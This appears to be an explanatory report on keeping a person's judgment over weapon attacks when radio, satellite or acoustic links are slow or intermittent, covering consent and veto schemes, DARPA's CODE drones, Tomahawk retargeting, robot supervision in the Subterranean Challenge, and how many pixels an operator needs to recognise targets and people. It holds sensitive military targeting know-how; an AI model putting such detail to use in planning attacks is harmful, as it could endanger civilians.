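# Human control of weapons over intermittent and low-bandwidth links

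## What a thin weapon link is and what a person decides over it

Some missiles, armed drones and underwater weapons can communicate with their operators only occasionally or at low data rates. A thin link is a radio, satellite or acoustic connection that is slow, delayed or often interrupted. Militaries and engineers have proposed or used several schemes for keeping a person's judgment over each attack when the link is thin, and the schemes differ considerably in how much of that judgment they preserve.

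Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road several hundred kilometres from its operator. Its software picks out a vehicle, classes it as a missile launcher and proposes it for attack, which is called a nomination. The satellite link is carrying only 4 kilobits (4,000 bits) per second. That is too slow for video, but it can carry a target snapshot, which is a small compressed picture with a few lines of data. A 10-kilobyte (80-kilobit) snapshot takes 20 seconds to arrive, and in that time the vehicle, driving at 36 kilometres an hour, travels 200 metres. The operator then has to approve or reject the attack based on a blurry picture of the vehicle and its reported position.

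The American arms maker Lockheed Martin tested something close to this in October 2005. Its Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, LOCAAS, was a miniature munition that searched an area for vehicles with a laser radar. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, it flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and could report the identity, location and time of what it detected, along with its own status. A US Air Force operator used a ruggedised laptop and the Globalstar satellite network to divert it to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range, and could also have aborted the attack, according to the company's account in SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes the aim as letting one operator monitor and control several searching munitions at once.

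The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes this in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) to defence leaders' fear of attacks on the wrong target, which increased with the search area and flight time. A data link could have eased that fear, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

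### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to strike to the impact. It is part of a sequence that soldiers call a kill chain: find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. Machines took over parts of this sequence decades ago. CNAS's examples are tracking targets, ranking them by priority, timing the shot and homing in on the target at the end.

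The steps require a link to carry very different amounts of data. To find targets, a person has to watch everything the sensor picks up, which means continuous video. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes drones of this kind, each of which needs continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. Identifying something the machine has already found may take only one picture. The decision itself is a single bit, though a usable message also needs a target number, a time and some proof that it is genuine. During the strike a person may still want to send corrections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Talking With the Weapons* describes a US standard for updating a munition's target in flight, changing it or aborting. A team at Eglin tried out the standard in more than 140 runs. Assessment takes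 a picture again, usually from another aircraft, because a munition that hits destroys its own camera.

As the link gets thinner, the machine takes over finding targets, and the person keeps the smaller, later decisions. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018) describes the same shift, in which low bandwidth encourages autonomy and autonomy moves people from piloting to supervising. The operator then sees only what the software nominates, within the frame it selected, so a bus full of passengers just outside that frame would not appear on the screen.

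### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually classify weapons by the person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, gives the standard definitions in *Army of None* (2018). With a human in the loop, the machine does its part and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine can run the whole cycle while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine completes the task without communicating back.

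Scharre's example of a weapon with nobody in the loop is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. It can search for enemy radars for over two and a half hours. The person who launches it chooses the area and time, and its software selects the radar. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for only about four and a half minutes, so whoever fires it must already have a particular radar in mind.

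These labels can change when contact is intermittent. Scharre gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner is on the loop while at home and able to rescue it from the bathroom. When the owner goes out, the same machine with the same software runs unsupervised. A drone that loses its link for twenty minutes changes category in the same way, without anyone having decided that it should. The supervised weapons in wide service today, such as the Patriot and Aegis air defences, mostly avoid this problem because the crew sits beside the machine and could in principle disable it by hand, which a supervisor at the far end of a thin link cannot do.

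The labels also don't show how much the person decides. The American CBU-105 bomb scatters 40 small warheads, each of which finds an armoured vehicle on its own. According to CNAS, the Pentagon counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group of targets. Sellers present most loitering munitions as having a "human in the loop", according to *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of this vocabulary, argues that placing a human in, on or next to the loop "does little to communicate what is actually happening". It also distinguishes information from control. An operator might watch an attack in full detail with no means of stopping it, or have a working abort button but no view of the attack.

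### Why links are thin and not simply cut

Distance is one reason a link may be thin, because direct radio needs a line of sight, which terrain and the curve of the earth soon block. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* describes the effect on the Shahed-136, an attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. Operators cannot control the basic model beyond line of sight. Versions that a pilot steers directly have much less range, and versions with mobile-phone modems allow only patchy control.

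A long-range link need not be thin, though. Farrell's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews now fly strike drones over satellite internet against targets roughly 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front, and that they pair other models with a reconnaissance aircraft that also serves as a radio repeater. Far older equipment does worse. In Heflin's *49 TES, SBIR contractors connect B-52 to Iridium Satellite constellation* (2021), a US Air Force officer calls the B-52 bomber's existing satellite service "too slow", at a time when the Air Force wanted to reprogram long-range weapons in flight.

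Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, varies with place and time. Scharre discussed it with Bradford Tousley, then director of the DARPA office responsible for CODE, a programme for drones that cooperate under one person's supervision. Scharre pointed out that even a person who only monitors needs some connection, and that an enemy would try to jam it. Tousley was unconcerned. He said jamming would happen, "but it won't be necessarily everywhere, all the time", and that blocking a link over 1,000 miles is different from blocking one between two missiles flying 300 metres apart. Even in heavy fighting, he said, "you still want some low data rate" to keep a person involved.

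That comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because data exchanged between two missiles in formation doesn't reach a commander unless a chain of relays carries it the rest of the way. Tousley also left open what the person would do with the small amount of data. When Scharre asked whether somebody would have to authorise every target, Tousley answered that this would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be more relaxed in a very intense war between equals. A person could use such a low data rate to approve each target, or only to follow the mission's progress.

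The war in Ukraine has since produced drones that can work without a radio link. Ukraine's National Guard uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. The news channel 24 Канал reports in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that other Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator.

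Russia has tested drones with no control link. On 6 July 2026 one of them killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and a small computer in drones of this type but no antenna for an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Without an antenna, nobody could have called off the attack. A crew had set the petrol station as the destination, and the software was to choose the final target on the approach, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

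Crews also keep links thin on purpose. Every transmission gives a listening enemy a chance to locate the transmitter, so stealthy aircraft use radio methods that are hard to detect or intercept. Scharre notes that these links are limited in range and bandwidth. A drone that has to stay hidden does best to send a short burst and then stop transmitting.

Seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres, so to communicate, a submerged weapon generally has to either use sound, which is slow and carries little data, or come up and raise an antenna. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, used neither method. It sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo with no further human involvement. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

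### Bandwidth, latency and contact windows

Bandwidth is how many bits per second a link carries. The 10-kilobyte snapshot that took 20 seconds at 4 kilobits per second would take 1.6 seconds at 50, the most that DARPA told CODE's developers to count on. A link can be faster in one direction than the other. SKYTRAC reports in *Case Study Platform Aerospace* (2023) that its satellite terminal delivered 22 kilobits per second up and 88 down on a long-endurance drone's flight from Deadhorse, Alaska, in December 2021. If "up" means out of the aircraft, as it usually does for satellite links, the same snapshot would take 3.6 seconds to send, and the faster direction would carry the operator's tiny reply.

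Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival, and more bandwidth does not remove it. FlightGlobal reported on an Israeli data link that relays video from a loitering weapon with a delay of less than 80 milliseconds, short enough for the operator to change targets in the final phase. The delay is much longer for a weapon under water, because sound travels only about 1.5 kilometres a second in the sea. An acoustic message takes 10 seconds to cross 15 kilometres, so a question and its answer take 20 seconds, not counting time to think.

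A contact window is a period in which the weapon and the operator can exchange messages. If the drone over the road has a 60-second window every half hour, still at 4 kilobits per second and with one second of latency each way, one snapshot finishes arriving at second 21. The answer has to leave by second 59, so the operator has 38 seconds to look and decide. If the drone sends two snapshots, the operator has less time to judge each, about 20 seconds for one and 18 for the other. Sending a third would take up the rest of the window, so its answer would have to wait for the next window, by which time the vehicle could be 18 kilometres down the road.

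### Four questions for comparing schemes

Four questions apply to every scheme for keeping a person's judgment over a thin link: what the weapon sends, what the person can send back, how old the information is when it is used, and what the weapon does if no answer arrives (its default on silence).

In the opening example, the picture is 37 seconds old when the operator's reply reaches the drone: 20 seconds for transmission, one for latency, 15 for the operator to look at it and one for the reply. If the drone then needs a minute to fly in, the picture is 97 seconds old at impact. The drone's own camera may have followed the vehicle all that time, so the vehicle's position need not be out of date. But the operator could not have considered anyone who walked up to the vehicle after the snapshot.

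The effect of a lost message depends on the control scheme. In a consent scheme, the weapon attacks only if a person approves, so losing the approval prevents the attack. In a veto scheme, the weapon attacks unless a person objects, so losing the veto lets the attack go ahead. A stored approval is a permission that the weapon or the network holds for later use, and an expiry is the time when a permission lapses unless somebody renews it.

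| Scheme | What the weapon sends | What the person can send back | Age of the information when used | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a target snapshot | A picture and a few lines of data for each nomination | Yes or no | Seconds to minutes | Holds fire |
| Stored or delayed approval | Nothing beforehand, or a snapshot some time earlier | A permission, perhaps with conditions | Minutes to hours | Attacks if the stored approval covers the target |
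| Scheduled check-ins with expiry | Status and nominations in each contact window | Renewal, change or withdrawal of authority | Up to the interval between check-ins, or until expiry if one fails | Carries on until expiry, then stops attacking |
| Veto | Notice of a coming attack, with a snapshot if the link allows | No | Seconds to minutes | Attacks |

LOCAAS is closest to the bottom row. Its designers built it to search, identify and attack without help, and the satellite link let an operator step in, so it would presumably have carried on if the link went down. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, issued seven years after the test flight, instead calls for a weapon to end its engagements or seek further input from an operator if it cannot complete them in the time its commander intended. Over a thin link, that input may not come. CNAS cites the directive in explaining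 why LOCAAS was never fielded.

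## Sending a picture of the target and waiting for approval

The simplest way to keep a person's consent over a low-bandwidth link is for the weapon to send a still image of each target it proposes and wait for an answer before firing. The main public example is DARPA's CODE programme, which ran from 2014 to 2019. DARPA invited bids in April 2014 and planned to spend about $54 million over three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014).

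DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a 2015 notice to industry, proposes software that would let existing drones and cruise missiles work as a team. DARPA wanted drones that needed smaller crews and missiles that could adapt when the situation changed. One person would command a team of six or more, according to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015). The aircraft would send recommendations, and the commander would approve them, reject them or tell the team to collect more data.

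### An attack on the commander's screen

A video of CODE's interface appeared online in May 2016, and Scharre describes it closely. The commander has four groups of two to four aircraft, called Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco, and gives them broad orders such as "orbit here". An attack then runs as follows:

1. The commander orders Disco Group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery in an area, and draws a box on the map. The aircraft fly into the box and divide the work among themselves.
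2. The aircraft find suspected targets, and the screen shows what the software takes each one to be. The commander clicks to confirm a SCUD, which is a ballistic missile, and some anti-aircraft artillery. These clicks do not permit an attack.
3. A few seconds later a tone announces a strike plan. The software is 90 per cent confident that it has found an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system, and the plan includes a photo.
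4. The commander opens the plan. Under the photo is a diagram with a brown patch around the target, marking where the strike might cause damage. A hospital lies just outside the patch.
5. The commander clicks "Yes", which approves the engagement.

The commander separately judges what the object is and whether to attack it in that place. The second judgment matters more than the video suggests. The order covered anti-aircraft artillery and an SA-12 is a missile system, so drawing the box hadn't clearly settled whether this target belonged in the mission, and the commander settled that with the final click.

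If the 90 per cent figure is accurate, one in ten such nominations is wrong, and the commander relies mainly on the photo to tell which. The photo doesn't help with the hospital unless the building is in the frame, so the commander depends on the diagram for that. If the software has placed the target 50 metres from its true position, the patch on the diagram is also 50 metres out.

DARPA's technical instructions, which Scharre quotes, required developers to provide a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset", meaning a set of small cropped images, so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase about human judgment comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which, as Scharre notes, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The wording of the instructions therefore required images but did not require anyone to wait for the commander's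 answer.

### How many pictures the link can carry

CODE's developers could count on 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. Scharre estimates that a useful snapshot takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, enough for an untrained person to make out a truck or a military vehicle. It is less clear whether that is enough to approve an attack. The table gives the sending times for CODE's link, the 4-kilobit link in the opening example and a slower one.

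| Snapshot size | At 2.4 kilobits per second | At 4 kilobits per second | At 50 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 33 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 15 kilobytes | 50 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 20 kilobytes | 67 seconds | 40 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

These are minimum times, because error correction and encryption use up part of a real link.

At 50 kilobits per second, the commander is slower than the link. If six aircraft each nominate a target at the same moment, each with a 15-kilobyte snapshot, all six pictures arrive within about 14 seconds. If the commander takes 15 seconds over each, the last answer goes out after about 92 seconds, and the last picture has waited on the screen for about a minute. To keep up with the link, the commander would have to decide on each target in 2.4 seconds.

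At 2.4 kilobits per second, the same six pictures take five minutes to arrive, and the commander is idle for 35 of every 50 seconds. The vehicle in the opening example would travel 3 kilometres in those five minutes. At 8 kilobits per second, a picture of this size arrives in 15 seconds, the same time the commander takes to decide. More bandwidth wouldn't speed up the approvals unless the commander spent less time on each, but it could carry a larger picture or a second view.

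### Asking for a closer look

A commander who can only say yes or no has to guess when the picture is unclear. In 2015, DARPA proposed letting the commander order the team to collect more data, which avoids the guess but takes time. Suppose an aircraft needs 30 seconds to fly round to the other side of the target, and latency is one second each way. If the snapshot is 15 kilobytes, the commander sees the second view about 34 seconds after asking on a link of 50 kilobits per second, and about 82 seconds after asking on a link of 2.4 kilobits per second.

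Contact windows make this harder. In the earlier example of a 60-second window at 4 kilobits per second, the first 10-kilobyte snapshot arrives at second 21. If the operator studies it for 15 seconds and then asks for another angle, the drone gets into position at second 67, after the window has closed. The operator can't receive the second picture until the next window, about half an hour later.

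Several aircraft working together can avoid some of this delay, because one of them may already have the other angle. DARPA's 2015 notice lists varied viewing angles and different types of sensor as ways to improve identification, and Scharre mentions a CODE video in which the aircraft look at a target from several directions and share what they see. This sharing helps the software first, and it helps the commander only if the aircraft also send back the extra views, each of which uses as much bandwidth as the original snapshot.

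### A missile that circles while a person decides

A weapon can also give the person more time by loitering in a holding pattern. The US Navy's Tomahawk Block IV, a cruise missile with a two-way satellite link, can do this. Lieutenant Byrnes, the strike warfare officer of the destroyer USS Stethem, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that controllers can request a missile's status in flight, switch it to an alternative planned before launch, give it a new route and target, or have it take a picture along the way. They can also send just a new target position, but the missile then flies straight there on a route that doesn't account for terrain, enemy defences or other airspace restrictions.

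In a 2015 test, the destroyer USS Gridley launched a missile off southern California. The missile photographed a site, sent the image over a UHF satellite link, and circled while strike controllers at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain chose a new aim point on San Nicolas Island. It then hit that point in a vertical dive. The test was also meant to show that controllers in several headquarters could redirect many missiles at once, but Raytheon (2015), the manufacturer, says that only one missile was real and the rest of the salvo was simulated by computer.

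Raytheon's announcement calls the photo battle damage imagery, which normally means a picture of what an earlier strike has done. But Chris Sprinkle, who managed the Tomahawk programme at Raytheon, told the defence news site Warrior Maven that the missile photographed a set point so that a controller could judge whether there was a target there. He said the controller decided that there was, worked out its coordinates from the photo and sent them to the missile. If Sprinkle's account is right, the controller had a larger part in this attack than CODE's commander has in the video, because a person rather than the machine found the target, though the controller could find only what was in that one frame.

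Fuel limits how long a missile can wait for approval. The Tomahawk has a top speed of 550 miles (885 kilometres) an hour and a range of more than 900 nautical miles (about 1,670 kilometres), according to Warrior Maven. If circling burns fuel as fast as flying straight does, each minute of waiting uses up about 15 kilometres of range. A missile fired at a target 1,000 kilometres away could wait about 45 minutes, while one fired at a target at the edge of its range could not wait at all.

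Forty-five minutes is plenty of time to send a picture, consult a lawyer and ask for another pass. A fixed building will still be there after the wait, but if a mobile launcher drives off, coordinates taken from the photo no longer give its position. Raytheon told Warrior Maven that the target in the test represented a mobile missile threat. The test therefore shows that messages can be sent from California to Bahrain and back, but not whether the method works against a target that moves during the wait.

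Neither Raytheon nor Sprinkle described what the missile would have done if Bahrain had not replied. In a scenario that Byrnes sketches, a circling missile already has a less important target, planned before launch. If no message arrived, such a missile might go on to attack that target with only a person's earlier permission.

### When CODE's aircraft did not have to wait

CODE had the same ambiguity. In a second video that Scharre describes, a person picks out a surface-to-air missile site and sends two teams of aircraft to destroy it. When a "critical pop-up target" appears on the way, Team A turns to attack it and Team B carries on to the original target. A supervising commander could intervene, but the aircraft need no further permission. In the terms used here, the mission combined a consent scheme for the site with a veto scheme for the pop-up target.

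DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes a commander who circles some aircraft on the screen, names them Group 1 and sends them to search part of the map. The software gives their old tasks to the remaining aircraft and displays the new plan. It then carries out the plan at once or waits for approval, depending on rules fixed before the mission. DARPA wrote this about plans in general and did not say whether attacks would always have to wait for approval. The programme's web page, *CODE*, is no clearer. It says that the supervisor approves or disapproves the team's actions and that the aircraft engage targets "under established rules of engagement".

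The agency then tested the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Over three weeks in 2018, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft acted as strike weapons against a simulated air defence system. A commander gave them objectives and supervised at first. Then the testers denied the aircraft communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft kept searching, engaged planned and unexpected targets, and pursued their objectives "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).

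A final demonstration followed in February 2019, with six real drones called Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual ones. The team flew four runs against virtual targets without communications or GPS. According to DARPA (2019), drones that lost contact had previously gone back to their last programmed mission, but drones with CODE could share information and adapt to new targets and threats without the operator. DARPA then handed the software to the Navy.

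These tests are good evidence that a team of drones can keep working through an interruption, but they provide very little evidence about human approval. DARPA did not report how many snapshots the aircraft sent, how long the commander took over each one, how many attacks the commander refused, or who authorised the attacks on unexpected targets. The commander may have approved some of those attacks during brief contact, since Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* describes the aircraft using small gaps in the jamming for short bursts of data. The aircraft presumably carried out the rest under rules set before takeoff.

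Defense One doubted that an armed drone with so little bandwidth could tell a commander enough for an informed choice. That doubt is only partly justified, because at 50 kilobits per second a gap of two or three seconds is long enough to send one snapshot, so the link itself allows approval through short bursts. The commander would still need a second gap to send the answer, and if none came in time, a strict consent scheme would lose the target. By contrast, the approach DARPA demonstrated at Yuma kept the aircraft working toward their objectives.

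Engineers still refer to CODE. *GURU* (2026), a technical paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites it as the alternative to having at least one operator for every aircraft. The paper's design leaves authorisation with a person.

### Supervisors and robots underground

DARPA did not publish figures on approvals for CODE, but such figures exist for a civilian contest, the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. In its final in September 2021, teams of robots had 60 minutes to search tunnels, a mock subway station and caves for 40 objects, such as backpacks, fire extinguishers and mannequins. Each team had one human supervisor. When a robot's software recognised an object, it reported the type and position, with a picture if a camera had found it, and the supervisor decided whether to submit the report to the judges. A report scored if it named the object correctly and placed it within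 five metres. Approving a false report only used up one of a limited number of attempts, so the supervisors had much less reason for caution than someone approving an attack.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) analyses the run of Team MARBLE, which came third with 18 objects. Its robots sent 21 reports of objects found by camera. Ten were false alarms and five were repeats of objects that had already scored. The supervisor ignored these 15 and approved the other six, all of which scored. Without that check, nearly half of the camera reports submitted would have been false alarms. The false reports that the supervisor did submit were mostly gas alarms, which the robots located with a gas sensor rather than a camera.

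The supervisor also found five objects that the software had missed, four in live images from the robots and one in stored images near the end. If the robots had sent only nominations, nobody would have seen these images. The robots sent one compressed image per second, which came to 51.6 megabytes over the hour. A 50-kilobit link running without a break carries 22.5 megabytes in an hour, so CODE's commander could not have received even half of these images. The robots passed six more objects without reporting them. Information about three reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice it, and the other three were in places where the robots had no contact.

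MARBLE's robots otherwise ran by themselves, and after launching them the supervisor took over the steering only five times, for 217 seconds on average. Two of these interventions, one to steer through a narrow cave passage and one to steer through fog, led to eight of the team's 18 points. Two others lasted less than half a minute each and were precautions to stop robots leaving the course. In the remaining one, the supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to walk a robot down stairs and failed because the connection kept dropping. An intermittent link hampers steering far more than approval, because steering needs a steady stream of commands and approval needs only one short message.

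The winning team, CERBERUS, showed its supervisor a picture of each reported object with a box around it, and the supervisor could accept the report, reject it or change the type of object (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). Two of the team's 23 points came from objects that the software had found but named wrongly and the supervisor corrected. If the supervisor could only have accepted or rejected these reports, the choice would have been between submitting a wrong name and rejecting a real find. A robot that was out of range stored its reports and sent them when it regained contact.

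The supervisor could also request more data, such as a detailed laser scan of a robot's surroundings, but could receive images from only one selected robot at a time. After each switch to another robot, the supervisor had to request its map or sensor data again and wait, sometimes for several seconds. Tranzatto and colleagues call this switching the supervisor's main limitation.

Too many reports also slowed the team down. The engineers had set the alarm threshold for carbon dioxide at half the official level, expecting the supervisor to sort out the results. Between minutes 10 and 15, one robot sent 30 gas reports, which piled up as the supervisor worked through them in order of arrival. The team scored nothing from minute 15 to minute 33. In a consent scheme for weapons, a backlog like this would delay attacks without causing any, unless the commander started approving requests faster to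 clear it.

Another CERBERUS robot got stuck when a moving obstacle blocked its way. Its software automatically sent it back along its earlier path, which the obstacle also blocked, and only the supervisor could cancel this routine. The robot was out of radio range, so the supervisor did not know it was still working and could not have contacted it anyway. The robot stayed stuck there for the rest of the run. When a second robot had the same problem within range, the supervisor cancelled its routine and sent it to explore somewhere else.

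## What a person can recognise in a small compressed picture

Scharre estimates that 10 to 20 kilobytes are enough to make out a truck or a military vehicle, while Defense One doubts that so little bandwidth allows an informed choice. Neither source cites a test, but both could be right, because a commander might make out a truck and still know too little to decide whether to attack it.

What a person can recognise in a compressed picture depends less on file size than on how many pixels fall across the object and how much detail the compression leaves in them. A 10-kilobyte file can hold a close view of one wheel or a blurred view of a village. Military researchers have studied the effect of the number of pixels across an object since the 1950s and the effect of compression since at least the 1970s.

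### Line pairs across a target

In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, showed volunteers scale models of military targets through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He described the sharpness of each view by the number of line pairs (one dark stripe and one light) that an observer could have made out across the target's smallest dimension.

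The Johnson criteria give the number of line pairs observers needed for a 50 per cent chance of success at each task. They needed about 1 to detect something of military interest, 1.4 to see which way it was pointing, 4 to recognise its class, such as tank or jeep, and 6.4 to identify which model of tank or jeep it was. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives margins of 20 to 25 per cent on these figures.

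A 50 per cent chance is a poor basis for an attack. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, published a formula for other probabilities:

P = x^E / (1 + x^E), where x = N / N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7x

N is the number of line pairs across the target, and N50 is the number that gives a 50 per cent chance. When N is 1.75 times N50, the exponent E is about 3.9 and the probability P is 90 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of identifying a vehicle therefore takes about 11 line pairs, compared with 6.4 for a 50 per cent chance. Other versions of the exponent are in use, and Leachtenauer calculates that with one of them the 90 per cent level takes 3.56 times as many line pairs as the 50 per cent level.

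These figures are averages, and Sjaardema and colleagues collect studies showing how far single cases differ from them. In one, the number of line pairs needed for detection rose from 0.5 in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. In another, the share of aircraft that people identified correctly varied by as much as 60 per cent with the viewing angle. In a test with letters and digits, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. Training also changes behaviour. In a 1995 experiment, soldiers tended to react to a possible target at once, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain. Scharre's untrained person might therefore be slower than a soldier but also more careful.

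### A vehicle and the people beside it

Suppose a drone photographs a vehicle 2.3 metres high from the side. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so 6.4 line pairs across the vehicle's height take about 13 pixels, and each pixel can cover no more than 0.18 metres. At that scale, a 320 by 240 pixel picture covers about 58 by 43 metres. It has 76,800 pixels, so a 10-kilobyte file allows about one bit per pixel and a 20-kilobyte file about two.

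A person half a metre wide standing beside the vehicle spans 2.8 pixels, or 1.4 line pairs. By Johnson's formula, the operator has a 77 per cent chance of noticing that somebody is there and a 4 per cent chance of recognising what kind of person it is, though his figures come from military targets and apply only roughly to people. If the scene is cluttered and detection takes 2.5 line pairs, the chance of noticing anyone falls to about 14 per cent. A standing adult is nine or ten pixels tall and a six-year-old about six, so an operator might pick out a child by height from the side, but not from above or if people are crouching.

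An operator needs a much closer view to see what someone is carrying. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, used a thermal camera at four distances to film a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest, including rifles, an axe and a shovel. Seventeen observers had to choose which of the 13 they were seeing, with no time limit. The provisional standard Adomeit derived from the results is 2.5 line pairs across 0.24 metres to see that the person is holding something, 3.5 to tell weapons from civilian equipment and 5 to name the object. He cautions that these figures still need testing with other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the objects and people who are moving.

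The table gives the coarsest scale at which a person has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each task. The last row uses Adomeit's figure and the others use Johnson's.

| What the operator has to see | Line pairs | Metres per pixel | Ground covered by 320 by 240 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a vehicle is there | 1 | 1.15 | 368 by 276 metres |
| The class of vehicle | 4 | 0.29 | 92 by 69 metres |
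| The model of vehicle | 6.4 | 0.18 | 58 by 43 metres |
| That a person is there | 1 | 0.25 | 80 by 60 metres |
| What kind of person it is | 4 | 0.06 | 20 by 15 metres |
| Whether the person holds a weapon or a tool | 3.5 | 0.034 | 11 by 8 metres |

Showing the vehicle takes little data. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels at 0.18 metres per pixel covers a square about 11.5 metres wide and takes 1 kilobyte at two bits per pixel. The full picture of 58 by 43 metres takes about 19 kilobytes at the same quality, and most of those bytes show the ground around the vehicle. For a person to tell a rifle from a shovel anywhere on that ground, the drone would have to send about 27 times as many pixels. That is roughly half a megabyte, which would take more than 17 minutes to send at 4 kilobits per second.

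### Why the US Army replaced the Johnson criteria

The Johnson criteria depend only on the finest stripes an observer can make out. Suppose two cameras reach the same limit, but the first shows all coarser detail at four times the contrast needed to see it and the second at 16 times. The second gives a much clearer picture, but both get the same Johnson score. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason and say the flaw makes predictions inaccurate for many modern imaging systems.

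Their replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, counts detail of every size. For each stripe width, it divides the target's contrast by the lowest contrast at which an observer can see stripes of that width through the camera and display, then takes the square root. It adds the results from the coarsest stripes to the finest visible ones and scales the total by the target's size and distance. In the example, the square roots are two and four, so the second camera scores twice as high.

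The score, V, goes into a formula like Johnson's, with V50 as the value that gives a 50 per cent chance. V50 has no standard value, so researchers have to measure it for each combination of camera, scene and target. Sjaardema and colleagues pass on a rough rule that V50 is 2.7 times the old N50, which would make it about 17 for identifying a vehicle. The Army had rated the difficulty of searching different terrain in Johnson's units, so *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* looks for a way to convert between the two. By 2017 the Army's combat simulations were using a TTP method for all imaging sensors, with new criteria for people and for urban settings (Hixson, Miller and Mazz, *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations*, 2017).

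The change matters for snapshots because compression can remove detail from a picture without reducing the number of pixels. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds off the strength of each pattern, and the finest patterns usually lose the most precision. A heavily compressed snapshot may still have 13 pixels across the vehicle, but they carry less detail than 13 pixels in the original, so the scales in the table are best cases.

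### Experiments with compressed pictures

*Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports the closest experiment to controlling weapons over a low-bandwidth link. The US Army expected jammers to attack the video link of a new reconnaissance drone, so the researchers tested how far the video could be compressed before operators stopped finding targets. They photographed plastic models of five military vehicles (a tank, a self-propelled gun, an armoured personnel carrier, a truck and a jeep) and placed the images in aerial photographs of New York State that resembled the expected battlefield in Europe. They then compressed the pictures at five settings, from 6 bits per pixel down to 0.4.

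Twelve employees of Hughes Aircraft, the contractor, acted as drone operators. Half looked for single vehicles and half for groups of ten. The camera zoomed in by steps, from 3 television lines across the vehicle's height to 47 (two to three television lines make up one line pair). At each step, the operators said whether they saw a target and, if they could, which type it was.

| Bits per pixel | Lines needed to detect | Lines needed to recognise |
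|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

Compression did no noticeable harm down to 1.6 bits per pixel but a lot below that. At 0.4 bits, the operators never found 24 per cent of the single vehicles, even at full zoom. A square patch of ground as wide as the vehicle is high takes 9.3 × 9.3 × 1.6 = 138 bits at the 1.6 setting. It takes 139 bits at 0.8 and 199 at 0.4, because the operators needed a closer view to make up for the lost quality. With this equipment, halving the bits per pixel from 1.6 to 0.8 did not reduce the data needed to show a recognisable vehicle, and halving them again increased it.

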